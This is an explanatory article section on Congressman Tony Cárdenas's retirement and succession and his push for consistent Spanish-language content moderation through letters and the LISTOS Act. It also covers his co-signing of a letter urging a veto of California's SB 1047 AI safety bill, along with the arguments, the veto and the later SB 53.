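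### Retirement and succession

On November 20, 2023, Cárdenas, then 60, announced that he would leave Congress when his term ended. He said he had once expected to do the job for only a few years and still had the energy for another career, one that didn't take him to Washington "32 weeks out of the year," according to The Hill's *California House Dem Cárdenas won’t run for reelection*. A year later he told Roll Call that the idea of leaving had come to him around his 60th birthday, after what he called a "very intense career," and that he had grown surer over the following months.

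He did not mention the DCCC as a reason, but he turned 60 only a few months after losing his second chance at it, and that loss probably played some part. His elections had also become closer. He won about three-quarters of the vote against Richard Alarcón, a fellow Democrat, in 2016, but 57 percent in 2020 and 59 percent in 2022 against another Democrat, Angélica Dueñas. Those were still comfortable wins, and there is no sign that he feared losing. He also disliked what the House had become, complaining that the members who got the most attention were the ones who screamed at colleagues or swore in committee.

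Jeffries, who had passed over Cárdenas a year earlier, called him "a champion for children and families" in Roll Call's *California Rep. Tony Cárdenas won’t run again* (2023).

Cárdenas had already chosen a successor, Luz Rivas, an Assembly member who also grew up in Pacoima. He met her when she was running DIY Girls, a Pacoima nonprofit that introduces girls to science and engineering. He and Alex Padilla, his first campaign manager, later recruited her to run for the Assembly. Before he announced his retirement, he went to see her and asked, "So, are you ready to be a congresswoman?"

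MyNewsLA reported that Rivas declared her candidacy, with Cárdenas's endorsement, the day he announced his retirement. This gave her a head start over other potential candidates. She won 49 percent in the March 2024 primary. Benito Bernal, a Republican, took second place, about 1,600 votes ahead of Dueñas, so Rivas faced a Republican instead of another Democrat in a heavily Democratic district. She beat him 70 percent to 30 in November and won re-election in 2026.

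The Los Angeles City Council honored Cárdenas on December 13, 2024, and declared November 1 Tony Cárdenas Day. The council had planned the ceremony for November 1 but postponed it because of the Dodgers' World Series parade, according to the San Fernando Valley Sun. Wendy Greuel, who had beaten him in his first council race, took part. His term in Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

### Why Latino voters moved toward Trump

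Cárdenas left just after an election in which many Latino voters moved toward the Republicans. His own district, where about two-thirds of residents are Hispanic, also shifted. Biden won it by 52 points in 2020, and Kamala Harris won it by 35 in 2024.

When Roll Call asked him why, he said that Trump tells people what they want to hear and that many Latinos, especially men, "bought those lies." He compared Trump's supporters to people hooked on QVC, the television shopping channel, who spend hard-earned money on things they have been persuaded they need.

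The interviewer then raised a rival explanation from some strategists, that Republicans had won Latinos over by treating them as working-class voters and not as a minority group. Cárdenas didn't dispute it. He recalled Cruz Bustamante, a former Assembly speaker, telling reporters that Latinos wanted good schools, well-paid jobs and safe neighborhoods. "Sounds like what every other American wants," Cárdenas said. He added that campaigns should try to speak to people in their own language and ask what matters to them, instead of only checking whether they agree with a list of issues.

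Cárdenas's second explanation, that the party talked to Latinos about the wrong things, is more useful than his first, that Trump fooled people. Democrats can change what they talk about, but if voters were fooled, they can do little except wait for the disappointment. The second explanation is also closer to how Cárdenas first won office, when he played down ethnicity and ran as a businessman. District totals can't show which explanation is right, because they don't separate people who switched parties from people who stayed home.

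### After Congress

Cárdenas told Roll Call that he would go back to business and probably do "some kind of consulting." He told the San Fernando Valley Sun that he had no concrete plans but would likely serve on nonprofit boards. There is no reliable public account of his work since January 2025.

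## What did he propose on online platforms and AI, and why did he oppose SB 1047?

Most of Cárdenas's work on technology in Congress grew out of his complaint that social media companies enforce their rules less well in Spanish than in English. He helped lead three rounds of letters about it and then introduced a bill, the LISTOS Act, which did not pass. His best-known act on AI was signing an August 2024 letter with seven other California Democrats that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. No separate statement by Cárdenas on SB 1047 has been found, so it is unclear which of the group's arguments mattered to him.

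### Letters to the platforms

In July 2021 Cárdenas wrote to Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and the neighborhood social network Nextdoor about content moderation, in which staff or software find and remove posts that break a platform's rules. Twenty-three colleagues and two senators, Amy Klobuchar and Ben Ray Luján, Cárdenas's predecessor at BOLD PAC, joined him. They complained of viral Spanish-language posts promoting human smuggling, vaccine hoaxes and election misinformation, according to the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Klobuchar, Cárdenas Lead Colleagues Urging Tech CEOs to Combat Spanish-Language Disinformation*.

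Only the companies knew how big the gap between languages was, and Facebook and Twitter had already failed to supply figures that members had requested. So the July letter to Facebook was mostly a request for data, due by August 13:

- the five languages that its American users see most, and roughly how many people see each;
- the number of moderators working in each language, where they live, what they earn and whether they are employees or contractors;
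- whether moderators read a post in its original language or in a machine translation;
- how well the software that flags posts works in each language, with figures such as precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches).

These were good questions. Recall in Spanish and in English, side by side, would have gone a long way toward settling the argument.

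In April 2022, Cárdenas led a second letter with Luján, Klobuchar and Senator Bob Menendez, which said Facebook had replied but had not directly answered the earlier questions. According to the letter, Facebook mainly credited "a whole package of AI technologies" for a worldwide rise in the hate speech it removed. The members had no reason to be generous in summarizing the reply, but if their summary is fair, Facebook answered a question about Spanish with a global total.

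The April letter went to Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, and concerned the war in Ukraine. According to the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Menendez, Klobuchar, Cárdenas Urge Meta to Combat Russian Media Spanish-Language Disinformation*, RT en Español, the Spanish-language arm of a Russian state broadcaster, had more than 18 million Facebook followers and was repeating the Kremlin's justifications for the invasion. Meta had banned RT in the European Union but not in North America. The members asked what Meta would do about such outlets, how it would protect Spanish speakers from foreign campaigns in the 2022 elections, and whether any technical obstacle prevented it from publishing all its moderation figures by language.

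In November 2022, just before the midterm elections, the members wrote to YouTube about election misinformation. They cited reports of Spanish-language channels with over a million subscribers that had spread false stories for years, and that YouTube closed only after journalists wrote about them. YouTube had told Congress it was working on releasing more figures for languages other than English, including its "violative view rate," the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. The members did not believe it had done so. YouTube had also said that more than 20,000 people reviewed and removed misinformation, and the members asked how many of them worked in Spanish. They requested answers by November 21, almost two weeks after the election. The Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján published the letter in *Cárdenas, Menendez, Luján Call Out YouTube for Lack of Action*. No public reply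 has turned up.

Letters from members of Congress aren't binding on companies, and after sixteen months of asking, the members still lacked much of the data they wanted. Cárdenas then turned to legislation that would require companies to publish it.

### The LISTOS Act

Cárdenas introduced the Language-Inclusive Support and Transparency for Online Services (LISTOS) Act on June 5, 2023, with seven Democratic cosponsors. Luján led the Senate version.

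The bill, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies as *LISTOS Act* (2023), covered websites and apps where people post, share or search for other people's content. These included social media, search engines and messaging services with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States for three of the past 12 months.

The bill's main rule was that a platform's processes for finding and removing illegal or rule-breaking content must be "reasonably consistent" across all the languages in which it makes money. The bill barred the government from requiring a platform to act on any particular post or type of post, probably to answer the objection that officials would be deciding what people may say online. Because the bill required consistency but set no minimum standard, a company could in theory comply by moderating English content less.

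Platforms would also have had to offer their reporting tools and post their rules in every language in which they operate, and publish a report every year. Much of the report's required content came from the 2021 letter, including the number of moderators by country and language and the share of posts they review in the original language. The bill added revenue by language, the number of posts removed in each language, and average response times to users' complaints, but dropped the letter's question about moderators' pay.

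The bill would have required less information about software than the letter had requested. Each platform would have reported the performance figures it already monitored, which would have left the choice of figures to the platform. Counts of removed posts don't show how well the software works, because a low count in Spanish could mean that few people broke the rules or that the software missed most violations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, could have required platforms to report more information.

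The FTC would have written the detailed rules and treated violations as unfair or deceptive business practices, which can bring fines. State attorneys general could also have sued over inconsistent enforcement or missing tools, but not over a bad report. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, supported the bill because fraudsters often target people whose first language isn't English.

The bill's connection to AI is easy to overstate. Its 2023 text never mentions large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, although the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján Introduces Legislation to Increase Multilingual Content Moderation Enforcement and Transparency* presented the bill as a way to improve multilingual ones. The closest provision would have created an FTC advisory group on technology that works better in some languages than in others, such as speech recognition and language-processing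 software. The research money, $3 million a year for two years, would have gone through USAID, the foreign aid agency, to study hateful, false or violent content in other languages abroad and to build tools and word lists for spotting it.

The bill's last recorded step, according to Congress Docket's *LISTOS Act* (2023), was a referral to a subcommittee of Energy and Commerce, Cárdenas's own committee, four days after he introduced it. Republicans controlled the House, and no Republican had cosponsored the bill.

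Luján introduced a new version on December 17, 2025, almost a year after Cárdenas left Congress. U.S. Congress' *LISTOS Act of 2025* (2025) does name large language models among the technologies the advisory group would study. It exempts end-to-end encrypted messages, which the platform can't read, and languages with fewer than 100,000 users of a service in the United States. It also drops the USAID program; the Trump administration closed USAID that year. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where bills from the minority party usually don't advance.

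### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered AI models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these as models so advanced that none was yet known to exist. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning, or further training, such a model would have had the same duties. Most startups spent far less than either threshold.

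SB 1047 would have required developers to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or shut down the electric grid, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. A summary by the law firm Covington & Burling, *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024), lists the other main duties: written safety protocols, a yearly outside audit, reports of safety incidents, and the ability to shut a model down. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The bill also proposed whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

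The members sent their letter on August 15, 2024, the day an Assembly committee approved the bill with major amendments. Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, had suggested several of the amendments. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, Wiener dropped plans for a new state agency and the threat of perjury charges against developers, and allowed the attorney general to sue only if harm had occurred or was imminent.

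Cárdenas therefore signed a letter about a harsher bill than the one that reached Newsom. Zoe Lofgren, who led the effort, and Anna Eshoo, who represented part of Silicon Valley, wrote to the Assembly's speaker four days later, praising the amendments but still opposing the bill (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Cárdenas did not sign their letter, and it is unknown whether the changes would have satisfied him.

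### The case against the bill, and the replies

Lofgren had also made the Democratic case against the merger bill that Cárdenas voted against in 2022. The other signers were Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill. Cárdenas had announced his retirement nine months earlier and was not facing another election.

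Wiener's fullest reply predates the joint letter. Lofgren had sent him her own letter on August 7, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, with several of the same arguments. Wiener (2024) answered it on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, replied directly to the joint letter a week after it was sent. His reply, *Setting the Record Straight*, addresses Cárdenas and the other signers by name.

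The members first argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill relied on standards that did not exist yet. Wiener had answered that the field would always be changing, so waiting for settled standards would mean never passing a law. The bill referred to industry practice and to guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, so its requirements could change as knowledge improved. Gandhi added that the bill did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance, and that NIST had published some in July anyway. As Wiener acknowledged, that guidance was only a draft, so the members had a point about the state of the standards.

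It is less clear that the point counts against the bill, because the leading companies had already promised the White House that they would run tests like these. If the tests were good enough to promise, they were probably good enough to support a legal duty to take reasonable care. The difficulty would have come later, when a court had to decide what "reasonable" meant in a field with so little agreement.

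The members also objected that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of disinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. This argument is the closest to Cárdenas's own record, since he had spent three years on disinformation, but that doesn't prove it is why he signed.

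Wiener had replied that California passes bills one at a time, so a bill about catastrophes takes nothing away from a bill about deepfakes. About 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature, several on deepfakes and election material. Wiener turned out to be right, as Newsom signed 17 AI bills that season, including some on deepfakes and the labeling of AI content. Wiener also denied that the risks were science fiction, citing MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Gandhi called the choice between present and future harms a false one and wanted laws on both.

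The members' better argument, which got less attention, was that the federal government should control the physical tools needed to make a biological or chemical weapon, instead of the AI models that might explain how. Lofgren and Eshoo repeated this in their August 19 letter and added that a model released in another state would reach California over the internet anyway. Controls on equipment make sense whatever happens with AI, but they do nothing about cyberattacks, which require no special equipment and were the other half of Wiener's case.

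Open-source AI was the hardest question because once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other people can change it and the developer can't take it back. The members thought it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do." A coalition of technology and business groups took up this argument and cited the members' letter in its own veto request, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

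The bill's supporters had a complete answer on the shutdown requirement, which covered only the copies in a developer's own possession, as Wiener had told Lofgren. Their answer on liability was weaker. Gandhi pointed out that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model. But someone with bad intentions could do a lot for far less, and the original developer would still have to show that it had taken reasonable care. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that this would make developers answerable for "the whole chain of innovation." Supporters would say that a company should consider misuse before releasing a model it can never recall. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether some models are too dangerous to publish, and less about what the bill did.

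Finally, the members warned that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit." They said companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state. Wiener had heard the same prediction about California's privacy law, and it had not come true. He and Gandhi both noted that moving would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. A company could still have kept a particular model out of the state, but the best answer to that is Gandhi's argument that few would give up a market the size of the world's fifth-largest economy.

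The members supported parts of the bill. Gandhi acknowledged that they supported CalCompute, and they also supported whistleblower protections, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. The advocacy group that issued this statement later asked them to pass such protections in Congress.

The underlying dispute was about who should regulate AI. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that states should defer to Congress in some cases, including this one. Wiener answered that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks." Cárdenas's own experience supports Wiener's point, because the LISTOS Act had been in a subcommittee for 14 months when Cárdenas signed the letter.

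### The veto

The bill passed both chambers easily, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He agreed with the members that the technology was in its infancy and that the bill might hold back innovation, but his other reasons differed from theirs. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the rules should depend on how people use a system, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.

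The objection about small models is hard to reconcile with the members' letter, in which they worried about small companies and open-source developers. A law that covered smaller models would have regulated more of these companies and developers. Newsom also agreed with Wiener on one central question, writing that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

No one can say how much the letter influenced Governor Gavin Newsom. Google, Mozilla and many investors also opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi in a separate statement. But the letter, signed by eight Democrats, did make it easier for him to veto a bill from his own party.

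### SB 53 and federal law

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor," with transparency as its main tool. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's yearly audits and shutdown requirement. It also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute, the two parts of SB 1047 that the members had liked.

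Congress has done less. Lofgren welcomed the veto, saying that AI risk "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress was moving (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). In July 2026 Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, said he could not name one law with "any guardrails on AI" that House Republican leaders had passed that term (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). That is a little unfair, because the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, one of the harms the members had wanted lawmakers to address first.

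There was still no federal counterpart to SB 53 that summer. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block certain state AI laws for three years. The leaders of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic commission, declined to support the draft in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026).
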